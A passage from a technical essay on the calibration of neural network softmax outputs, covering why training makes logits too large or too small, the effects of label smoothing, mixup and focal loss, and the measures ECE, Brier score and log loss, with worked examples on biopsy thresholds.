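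Softmax outputs are positive, sum to one and keep the order of the logits even in an untrained network with random weights, so any match between the outputs and observed frequencies has to come from training. The blog post *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities* gives a small example of a mismatch, using a network with two softmax outputs that is right about 95% of the time on synthetic data. When its output was around 0.80, the network was right every time. It was underconfident in those cases, so the exponentials in softmax do not seem to always make the largest output too high.

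Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, but multiplying every logit by the same constant can change them a great deal. The table compares softmax with a cruder way of making scores sum to one, dividing each score by the total.

| Logits | Softmax outputs | Logits divided by their total |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 |
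| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

Tripling the logits cubes the ratio between any two outputs, so the ratio of the largest output to the second largest grows from 2.7 to about 20. The predicted class and the network's accuracy stay the same, but the loss changes. If the class with the second-largest output is the true one, the loss rises from 1.41 to 3.05. If the predicted class is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.05.

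A softmax output of 0.95 is inflated only if the class is the true one less than 95% of the time in such cases, which can't be determined from the logits alone. Softmax can produce any set of positive probabilities if the logits are their logarithms. For example, if the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, logits of about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 produce those outputs.

In one sense softmax is the cautious choice, because its output is the most even of all distributions with the same average logit. This follows from a known description of softmax, used in *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026), as the distribution that maximises the average logit plus the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

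Atarashi and colleagues nevertheless changed the softmax function, adding upper and lower bounds on its outputs, fitted on held-out data. This reduced calibration errors on four data sets. But these bounds compensate for logits that training got wrong, and would be unnecessary if the logits were right. They may also make decisions worse when error costs are unequal. One of their illustrations keeps every output between 0.04 and 0.75, and a floor of 0.04 would put every skin spot above a biopsy threshold of 0.01.

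The evidential networks that critics offer as an alternative to softmax have much the same last step. They compute a positive score for each class, representing the evidence for it, and divide each score by the total to get probabilities. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that every softmax network is a simplified evidential classifier, with the exponentials that softmax computes as the positive scores.

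The full evidential method also uses the total evidence, treating a small total as high uncertainty. Softmax discards the total. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 sum to about 11 and those of 12, 11 and 10 to about 245,000, yet the softmax outputs are the same. This loses information if the total means something, but cross-entropy gives it no set meaning because the loss depends only on the outputs.

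### Why small outputs need care

With two classes, a small increase in the logit difference raises an output s by about s(1 − s) times that increase. This factor falls from 0.25 at an output of 0.5 to 0.0099 at an output of 0.01, and the flattening near zero and one is called saturation.

Suppose the melanoma logit rises by 1 relative to the other logit. If the two were equal, the melanoma output rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the melanoma logit was 5 lower, the output rises from 0.007 to 0.018. That change would hardly show on a reliability diagram, but it multiplies the expected cost of leaving the spot alone by about 2.7 and moves the output past the biopsy threshold of 0.01. Thresholds for costly errors tend to lie in this flat part of the softmax curve. The charity's threshold for a $50 donor was 0.0136, and the bank's for very large payments was about 0.02.

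On the logit scale, the threshold p* becomes log(p*/(1 − p*)), so a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a logit difference of −4.6. If a donor's expected gift doubles from $50 to $100, the threshold falls by only 0.0068 in probability but by 0.7 in logits. Errors of a few tenths in a logit therefore matter about as much at such low thresholds as they do near 0.5, even though they barely change the output probabilities.

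Saturation also weakens the training signal. *Selective Matching Losses* (Shamir and Warmuth, 2025) shows that the slope of the function applied to a score determines how strongly the loss reacts to a small error in that score. For the sigmoid with cross-entropy, the same small logit error adds about 25 times less to the expected loss when the true probability is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. A bank looking for rare fraud has many low-probability cases, which partly offsets this. With a single score, adding a constant can move the steep part of the sigmoid to the region that matters. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so Shamir and Warmuth designed a modified version to get the same effect with several classes.

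Very large logits also cause rounding errors. In single-precision arithmetic, the format most networks use, an output becomes exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe networks that gave 1.00000 to many images, which then could not be ranked by confidence. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 before softmax made ranking possible again. In their tests, rounding lowered AUC only slightly, by at most 0.8 percentage points, and had no measurable effect in the networks they trained from scratch. Rounding affects outputs near one much more than outputs near zero, because single precision can store 0.00000001 accurately but rounds 0.99999999 to 1. A rare class's probability is therefore more accurate when taken from that class's own output, or computed from the logits, than when computed as one minus the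 other output.

### Comparing one case with another

Softmax keeps the order of the classes within a case, but not the order in which one class's logit places different cases. Here are two invented skin spots:

| | Melanoma logit | Mole logit | Keratosis logit | Melanoma output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spot B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Spot A has the higher melanoma logit, but spot B has the higher melanoma output, because the mole logit is high for A and low for B. Sorting patients by the melanoma logit will therefore give a different order, and a different AUC, from sorting them by the output. The output is the better choice because adding 10 to all of spot B's logits would move it to the top of the logit list without changing its outputs or the training loss.

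With three or more classes, multiplying all logits by the same positive number can also change how cases rank on the output for one class. Suppose spot C has logits of 0, 0.2 and −6 and spot D has 0, −0.6 and −0.6, with melanoma first in both. The melanoma output is 0.45 for C and 0.48 for D. Halving the logits changes these to 0.46 and 0.40, so C now ranks higher. This can't happen with two classes, because the output for a class depends only on its logit minus the other class's logit and always rises with that difference.

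### When the outputs equal P(y|x)

The case for softmax rests on the result, mentioned earlier, that cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the true frequencies. The proof is easiest with two classes. Take all the cases that share the features x, and let p be the fraction in class 1. The network has one number to choose for them, the logit difference d, which gives class 1 the output q = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The expected loss on these cases is

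L(d) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

As d rises, log q changes at the rate 1 − q and log(1 − q) at the rate −q. The slope of the loss is therefore

L′(d) = −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p.

The loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above it. Since q always increases with d, there is exactly one minimum, at q = p. The logit difference there is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of class 1. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as d goes to infinity, and the output only approaches p.)

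The loss over the population is the average of these expected losses over all x. A network that can represent the log-odds for every x can minimise them all at once, and any other outputs give a higher loss. So if training minimises cross-entropy over the population, this network's outputs equal P(y|x).

The same reasoning works for more classes, where the slope for each logit is again the output minus the true frequency. Bridle derived this difference for a single labelled case and called softmax and the logarithmic loss "natural partners". He also showed why exponentials are a sensible choice. If the features of two classes follow bell curves of the same shape, the true probability of each class is exactly a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the features, which a final softmax layer computes.

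Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, showed that the loss is lowest at P(y|x) even when the outputs are not required to sum to one. They also tested the result on artificial problems with known probabilities. A network with 24 hidden units and 4,000 training cases per class came close to the true curves, and its outputs summed to nearly one without this constraint. The estimates were worse with 1,000 cases per class or with only four hidden units. They were worst for rare inputs, because errors there barely affect the average loss.

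The proof assumes that the network can represent the log-odds. If it can't, the result may not hold. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with one feature and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3, so the true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression passes a straight line through a sigmoid, and it can't produce these steps because the line can't be flat across the overlap and steep on either side. Its best fit rises smoothly from about 0.2 to about 0.8 across the overlap, where the true probability is one half. Predicting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

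Calibration requires less than the full proof does. Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower the expected loss. A network can meet this condition even if its outputs are far from P(y|x), as output B was in the table of ten lesions.

Whether softmax outputs match class probabilities depends on the training loss as well as the network. *On Focal Loss for Class Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, 2021) notes that a method can choose the best class without its scores recovering the class probability, and gives support vector machines as an example. The same can happen with softmax if the loss is one minus the output for the true class, with no logarithm. With two classes, let p be the true probability of the first class and q the network's output for it. The expected loss is then a straight line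 in q, so it is lowest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below. A network that minimised this loss would always pick the more probable class, but its outputs would be useless for decisions that need a threshold other than one half.

When softmax gives the wrong probabilities, the error comes mostly from the logits. Softmax returns the right probabilities when given the right log-odds, but training on a finite set of cases often makes the logits too large.

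### Inputs unlike the training data

The proof covers only inputs that occur in the population. If someone gives the skin network a photograph of a shirt button, the outputs for melanoma, mole and keratosis must still sum to one, although the true chance of each is zero. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize any outputs for the button, since no such picture contributed to the loss.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that softmax outputs can be both meaningless and extremely confident. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When an input is multiplied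 by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the largest softmax output approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this but doesn't prevent it.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Pixel values have a maximum, so multiplied images are usually invalid and the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. But after Hein and colleagues brought the images back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

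The same paper contains good evidence that softmax isn't the cause. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training cases. Far from those cases, all the logits approach zero, so softmax gives every class a nearly equal share.

Hein and colleagues want a classifier to give every class the same output for inputs unlike its training data. Equal outputs suit a user who acts only on high confidence, but they are a poor guide when some errors are worse than others. With three classes, the button would get a melanoma output of 0.33, and the doctor with a threshold of 0.01 would order a biopsy.

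Pearce and colleagues argued that the theorem overstates the problem for ordinary unfamiliar images. They trained networks on one of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUC of 0.884, where chance would give 0.5. They think this happens because the last layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image usually has these features only weakly or in odd combinations, so its logits are closer together. Scaling up an input is the obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional drawing, but a photograph of a shoe differs from a handwritten digit in other ways.

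They also estimated what caused the 11.6-point shortfall in AUC. About 4.2 points came from unfamiliar images that fell in regions of high confidence and from ambiguous familiar images that rightly received low confidence. The other 7.4 came from familiar and unfamiliar images having the same features in the last layer. Networks pretrained on a large general collection reached an AUC of 0.995. These results all concern ranking, and Pearce and colleagues state that they show nothing about calibration. They also took the unfamiliar images from unrelated collections, which made them easier to tell from the familiar images than a rare skin disease is from a common one.

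*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one remedy for the extreme confidence by adding a class whose probability provably comes to dominate those of the original classes as the input moves far from the training data. This avoids the problem in Hein and colleagues' theorem because the original classes' probabilities no longer have to sum to one. The added class doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs that are close to the training data.

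According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), inputs close to the training data are the harder problem. Training a network to tell cats from dogs need not teach it what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the picture has the right features. Low confidence doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs either, because a familiar but ambiguous input should also produce low confidence. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, even a method that used the last layer's features instead of the softmax outputs had an AUC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs. They argue that neither larger models nor an extra class for unseen things removes the difficulty.

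Some information that could help exists inside the network but never reaches softmax. *CORE* (2026) points out that the final layer passes on only the part of the features that lines up with its class weights. Two images whose features differ only in the remaining part have identical logits, so no function of the logits could tell them apart.

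## Why does training leave outputs too confident or too cautious?

Cross-entropy averaged over a population is lowest when the outputs equal P(y|x). But a network trains on a limited set of cases, and a large network can usually learn the right class for every case, including the ambiguous ones. After that, it can lower the training loss further just by making its logits larger, which pushes the outputs towards zero and one. Several common training methods have the opposite effect and can leave the outputs too cautious.

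### Larger logits, lower training loss

In a network with two classes, a case's margin is the logit of its true class minus the logit of the other class, so a positive margin means the network classifies the case correctly. If every training case has a margin of 2, the output for the true class is 0.88 and the loss is log(1 + e^−2), or about 0.127. Doubling all the logits lowers the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss without changing any predicted class.

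Held-out cases are different because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose 90% of them have a margin of 2 and the other 10% have a margin of −2.

| Scale of the logits | Confidence | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The held-out loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.9. This requires a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a scale of about 1.1. Training continues well past that point because the 10% error rate can't be detected from the training cases.

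Suppose these are skin spots, and the network predicts "mole" for a group of which 10% are melanomas. At scale 4, the melanoma output is 0.0003 for each spot in the group. This is below the biopsy threshold of 0.01, so a doctor who trusts the outputs biopsies none of them. At scale 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the doctor biopsies them all, which is the right decision at that threshold. The ranking and the accuracy are the same at both scales.

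### Weights that grow without limit

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. With a single weight w and a loss of e^−w, it raises w at the rate e^−w, so after a long time t the weight is about log t and the loss about 1/t. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights grow and the loss falls at these same rates when a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training case correctly. The loss has no minimum at finite weights, because moving the weights further in a separating direction always lowers it.

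The direction of the weights converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weights while slowly turning them towards this direction. The turning can improve accuracy on new cases. But if the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out case, the growing length makes the held-out loss rise in proportion to log t, where t is training time.

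Soudry and colleagues also trained a deep network without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
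| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |

Some researchers advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training, because they think it can rise without the model getting worse. This is good advice for someone who only wants the most likely class, but bad advice for a bank that compares the outputs with a threshold for each payment, because the model's remaining mistakes come with more and more extreme outputs as training continues.

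The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under strict conditions, a single layer of a deep network, so it doesn't imply the CIFAR-10 results, though they illustrate it. Logits can also grow without making a network overconfident. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that larger margins don't by themselves imply poorer calibration, which results when accuracy fails to keep up with rising confidence. If the network in the first table were right on 99.97% of new cases, scale 4 would be the calibrated one.

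Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked calibration while a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates). With the Muon optimiser, calibration error fell almost to zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data. Muon produced unusually large margins between logits, which push outputs towards one. Such outputs are well calibrated on training cases that the network always gets right, but they make it overconfident when it misclassifies a test case. A calibration check on the training data would therefore have missed the problem.

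An experiment that restricts scale gives more direct evidence that scale causes overconfidence. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removed the part of each update that points along the current weights and would mostly lengthen them. Hedges proved that a simplified version of the method stops training where the loss can fall further only by scaling up confidence, not by improving the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the network trained with this method was as accurate as one trained normally, but it was less overconfident and had a lower test loss.

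If nothing limits the growth, it can eventually stop training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes this extreme case, in which rounding errors in softmax reduce the gradient to zero.

### What makes a network more overconfident?

Guo and colleagues saw the same split between loss and accuracy in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At epoch 250 they cut the size of the training updates tenfold, and test loss and test error both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their classifications.

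They also varied four features of the networks, again on CIFAR-100. Making a network deeper, or wider at a fixed depth of 14 layers, could reduce its classification error but worsened its calibration. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Using less of it worsened calibration, and calibration kept improving as they increased it well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

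Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality. They suggest that a larger network becomes more confident because it can reach a lower training loss, which fits the arithmetic above. They found it harder to explain the effect of batch normalisation. Size alone can't explain overconfidence, because some much larger networks trained since then are well calibrated.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the held-out loss into two parts to explain how a model can get better and worse at the same time. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the outputs, and the calibration error is the rest. In the first table, the refinement error is 0.325 at every scale, while the calibration error grows from almost nothing at scale 1.1 to 0.475 at scale 4. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10,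 the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, so the common practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss gave a compromise that minimized neither. They recommend stopping when the refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards.

The same conflict affects the choice of weight decay. Berta and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with many features, the two errors are lowest at different strengths of the penalty on the weights.

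### How regularisation lowers confidence

Regularisation limits how closely a network fits its training data, and it can easily lower confidence too far. Suppose we add a penalty of λs² to the training loss in the first example, where s is the scale of the logits. The loss now has a minimum at a finite scale:

| Penalty λ | Best scale on the training cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9 | 0.997 |
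| 0.091 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

At 90% accuracy, the first network is overconfident and the third is underconfident. The right penalty depends on the error on held-out cases, so you can't choose it from the training cases.

Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) traces their underconfidence mainly to too much weight decay in the final layer, which computes the logits. Adjusting the decay in that layer alone improved calibration far more than adjusting it throughout the network.

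**Label smoothing** changes the labels instead. With K classes and a smoothing rate ε, the label for the true class falls from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K, and the label for every other class rises from 0 to ε/K. Suppose a share p_k of the cases with features x belong to class k. Their average label for class k is then (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K, and if the network gives them outputs q_k, the expected loss is

−Σ_k [(1 − ε)p_k + ε/K] · log q_k.

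This is ordinary cross-entropy with the numbers in square brackets in place of the true frequencies, so the loss is lowest at

q_k = (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K.

The optimum therefore differs from P(y|x), except for a class whose probability is 1/K, so the outputs would be wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes the effect as "smoothing the true conditional being learned".

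The error is worst for rare classes. With two classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, a spot that is certainly harmless should get a melanoma output of 0.05 at the optimum, so every spot's output would exceed the biopsy threshold of 0.01. In a population with one melanoma in 3,744 spots, the average melanoma output would be about 188 times the base rate. The spots would keep their ranking, and subtracting ε/K and dividing by 1 − ε would recover the true probability, but only if training had reached the optimum.

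On a finite training set, label smoothing helps by giving the logits a finite target. When the network gets every training case right, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95 for a smoothing rate of 0.1, 0.90 for a rate of 0.2 and 0.80 for a rate of 0.4. If the network's accuracy on new cases is 90%, a rate of 0.1 leaves it slightly overconfident and a rate of 0.4 leaves it underconfident. A rate of 0.2 gives the right confidence, but only because smoothing happens to lower confidence by the same amount that accuracy drops between training cases and new ones.

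**Mixup** blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% mole and 30% melanoma gets labels of 0.7 and 0.3. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that mixup improves the calibration of single networks, and argues that the softened labels should account for part of the benefit, since label smoothing also helps without blending images.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that mixup can overcorrect and leave models underconfident. On CIFAR-100, they compared single networks with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Only the models trained with mixup were underconfident, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than the single mixup network. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so an ensemble has less overconfidence for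 mixup to correct. Across three kinds of ensemble, mixup improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Strong label smoothing also worsened calibration. When they applied mixup only to the classes on which the model was currently overconfident, they kept most of the accuracy and greatly reduced the calibration error. Cats and dogs received mixup in over 80% of epochs, while cars and ships received it in fewer than 10%.

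Heavily altering the training images can lower confidence even with ordinary labels. If random crops and colour changes make these images harder to classify than those the network is used on, outputs that match the frequencies on the altered images will be too cautious on normal ones.

**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy for each case by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the output for the true class and γ is a constant. With γ = 2, a case with q = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on cases where q is low. Charoenphakdee proves that the outputs that minimize focal loss still rank the most likely class first but generally don't match the true class probabilities. With two classes, the largest of these outputs is lower than the true probability of its class, unless that probability is 0.5 or 1.

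The same paper gives a formula that recovers the true probability from the optimal output. With γ = 2, an output of 0.8 means a probability of about 0.976, and the biopsy threshold, a probability of 0.01, corresponds to an output of about 0.15. A doctor who applied the 0.01 threshold directly to the output would biopsy spots whose real chance of melanoma was as low as about three in a million.

AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (2024) gives a simpler description of focal loss for two classes. Using it is almost the same as multiplying the logits by a constant during training and then applying a loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities. For γ = 2 the constant is between about 2.5 and 3, so at the optimum the network's own logits are too small by that factor. Real networks usually have logits that are too large,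 so the two errors can offset each other.

Charoenphakdee's experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, calibration was best with γ at 0 (plain cross-entropy) for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. The best value rose to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the training data. More overfitting requires a larger opposing error to offset it. The recovery formula improved calibration on a large set of house-number photographs but worsened it under standard training on CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 networks were far from the optimum that the formula assumes.

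No training loss seems to be best everywhere. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and a penalty on low-entropy outputs across eight imaging tasks. Before any correction, label smoothing and the entropy penalty together usually gave the best calibration on data that differed from the training data, but they often made calibration worse on data that resembled it. After a correction fitted on held-out cases, none of the other losses consistently beat cross-entropy. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* retrained only the last layer of networks in 15 settings and found that the best choice depended on where the features came from.

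### When minimising the loss does calibrate

Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their result that a model is calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower the expected loss. Let G be the most that any gentle adjustment of the outputs could lower the expected squared loss, where "gentle" means that the adjustment never changes faster than the output itself. Let c be the smooth calibration error, a measure of how strongly the model's errors vary with its output. Then

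c² ≤ G ≤ 2c.

If no gentle adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy.

Błasiok and colleagues think that good networks often meet this condition. A gentle adjustment is simple enough for a network to compute with a few extra layers, so training that minimised the loss should already have found any improvement such an adjustment could make. Logistic regression can't add layers, so it can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The argument for networks is plausible but doesn't prove that training behaves this way.

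It also assumes that a low training loss means a low loss on new cases, which is false for overfitted networks. For the network at scale 4 in the first table, dividing the logits by 3.6 would lower the held-out loss from 0.800 to 0.325, so the network is badly calibrated by Błasiok and colleagues' test. But the same change would raise the training loss from 0.0003 to 0.105, so gradient descent on the training cases moves the network in the opposite direction.

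Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, account for the difference between training cases and new ones. They study two-class models trained on n cases with squared loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smooth calibration error on new cases is at most

√(λ + e) + 6R + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

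Here e is how far training fell short of the minimum, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family of models can fit random labels. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the first term is 0.1. With 10,000 cases and 95% probability, the last is about 0.012. But R is about 0.5 for a family that can fit any labels, which makes the middle term about 3. The smooth calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless for such models. Large networks without much regularisation are often this flexible.

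The proof also requires that gently adjusting any model in the family gives another model in the family. Fujisawa and Futami show that this holds for one standard method with a single input but fails with several inputs, where they can prove only a weaker guarantee. Their results don't yet cover deep networks.

The theory fits the broad pattern of which networks are calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues note that the older image classifiers fitted small data sets perfectly, whereas many recent models train on so much data that their training loss nearly equals their loss on new cases. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to language models. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict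 text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models were no longer well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards and not on cross-entropy alone, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

Berta and colleagues warn that a well-calibrated pretrained model tends to lose its calibration when fine-tuned on a smaller data set, because repeated passes over the data bring back the risk of overfitting. A hospital that fine-tunes a large pretrained image model for many epochs on ten thousand skin photographs therefore can't rely on the original model's calibration.

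## How far off are the outputs when they are measured?

Published measurements of the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy range from less than half a percentage point to more than forty. Most of that variation comes from differences between networks and datasets. But the usual measure is also flawed, and a model can score well on it while its outputs are useless for making a decision.

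### The expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, as for a reliability diagram, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For n cases in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

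Here is an invented example with 1,000 skin spots in three bins:

| Confidence | Spots | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of spots × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, or 6.5%. The model's average confidence over all the spots is 0.84 and its accuracy is 0.795, a difference of 0.045. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and the absolute value keeps these errors from cancelling. If a model errs in the same direction in every bin, its ECE is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy.

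The ECE depends on how the bins are chosen, even for the same model and the same spots. Merging the two lower bins gives one bin of 500 spots with an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.71. The gap shrinks to 0.01 and the ECE falls to 0.045.

Narrow bins can make the measured error too large. A bin with few cases will show a gap by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and these gaps don't cancel across bins because the ECE averages their absolute values. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence close to 0.8 on every case. With 1,000 test cases split equally among 15 bins, its measured ECE will be about 0.04 on average, and with 100 bins it will be about 0.1. With 10,000 cases and 15 bins, it falls to about 0.012. Roschewitz and colleagues call the need for bins a major limitation of the ECE, partly because it makes the result sensitive to small test sets.

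The usual ECE also uses only the largest output, so it can miss the errors in the other classes that Resin and colleagues describe. Even with two classes, the ECE can be small when the output for a rare class has a large relative error. Suppose one spot in 3,744 is a melanoma and a network gives every spot a melanoma output of 0.02. Its confidence in "not melanoma" is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.9997, so the ECE is about 0.02. But the melanoma output is 75 times the base rate and above the biopsy threshold of 0.01, so a doctor who trusts it will biopsy every spot.

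If the network gives every spot the base rate instead, about 0.0003, the ECE drops to zero, but the doctor biopsies nobody. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that any predictor can be calibrated this way, like Dawid's weather forecaster. In the donation experiment, predicting the base rate for everyone was close to calibrated in this sense, yet using individual probabilities earned the charity another $2,390.

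### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures don't use bins, and a model can't get a perfect score on either by outputting the base rate for every case. The first is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. With two classes, it is the average squared difference between the output s for class 1 and the outcome y, which is 1 if the case belongs to class 1 and 0 otherwise. The second is log loss, the cross-entropy loss computed on test cases. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that no output has a lower expected score than the true probability.

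The ten invented lesions from earlier show how these measures differ from the ECE. Output A ranked the lesions correctly but gave 0.70 to five whose true probability was 0.2, and output B gave every lesion 0.6.

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.52 |
| Output B | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.080 | 0.25 |

Output B does as well as the true probabilities on ECE but is the worst of the three on the other two measures, because it doesn't separate the certain cancers from the milder lesions. A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model has poor calibration or poor ranking. Even the true probabilities have a Brier score of 0.08 rather than zero, since nobody can know in advance which of the milder lesions is malignant. A Brier score therefore means little without another model's score on the same cases for comparison.

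The Brier score and log loss differ most at small probabilities. If the network outputs 0.01 for a melanoma, the squared error is 0.98. If it outputs 0.0001, the squared error rises only to 0.9998, but the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. When the true probability is 0.01, outputting 0.001 raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, exactly as much as outputting 0.491 when the true probability is 0.5. The first error raises the expected log loss almost ninety times as much as the second. It also matters far more to someone with a biopsy threshold of 0.01, so log loss fits that decision better.

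### The Brier score as an average decision cost

The Brier score has a direct meaning for decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Elkan's formula gives a decision threshold of c, so a doctor who trusts the output s takes a biopsy whenever s is at least c. Now let c be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the spot is benign, the doctor pays c for a needless biopsy at every threshold up to s. The average cost is

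∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.

If the spot is malignant, the doctor pays 1 − c for a miss at every threshold above s, and the average cost is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

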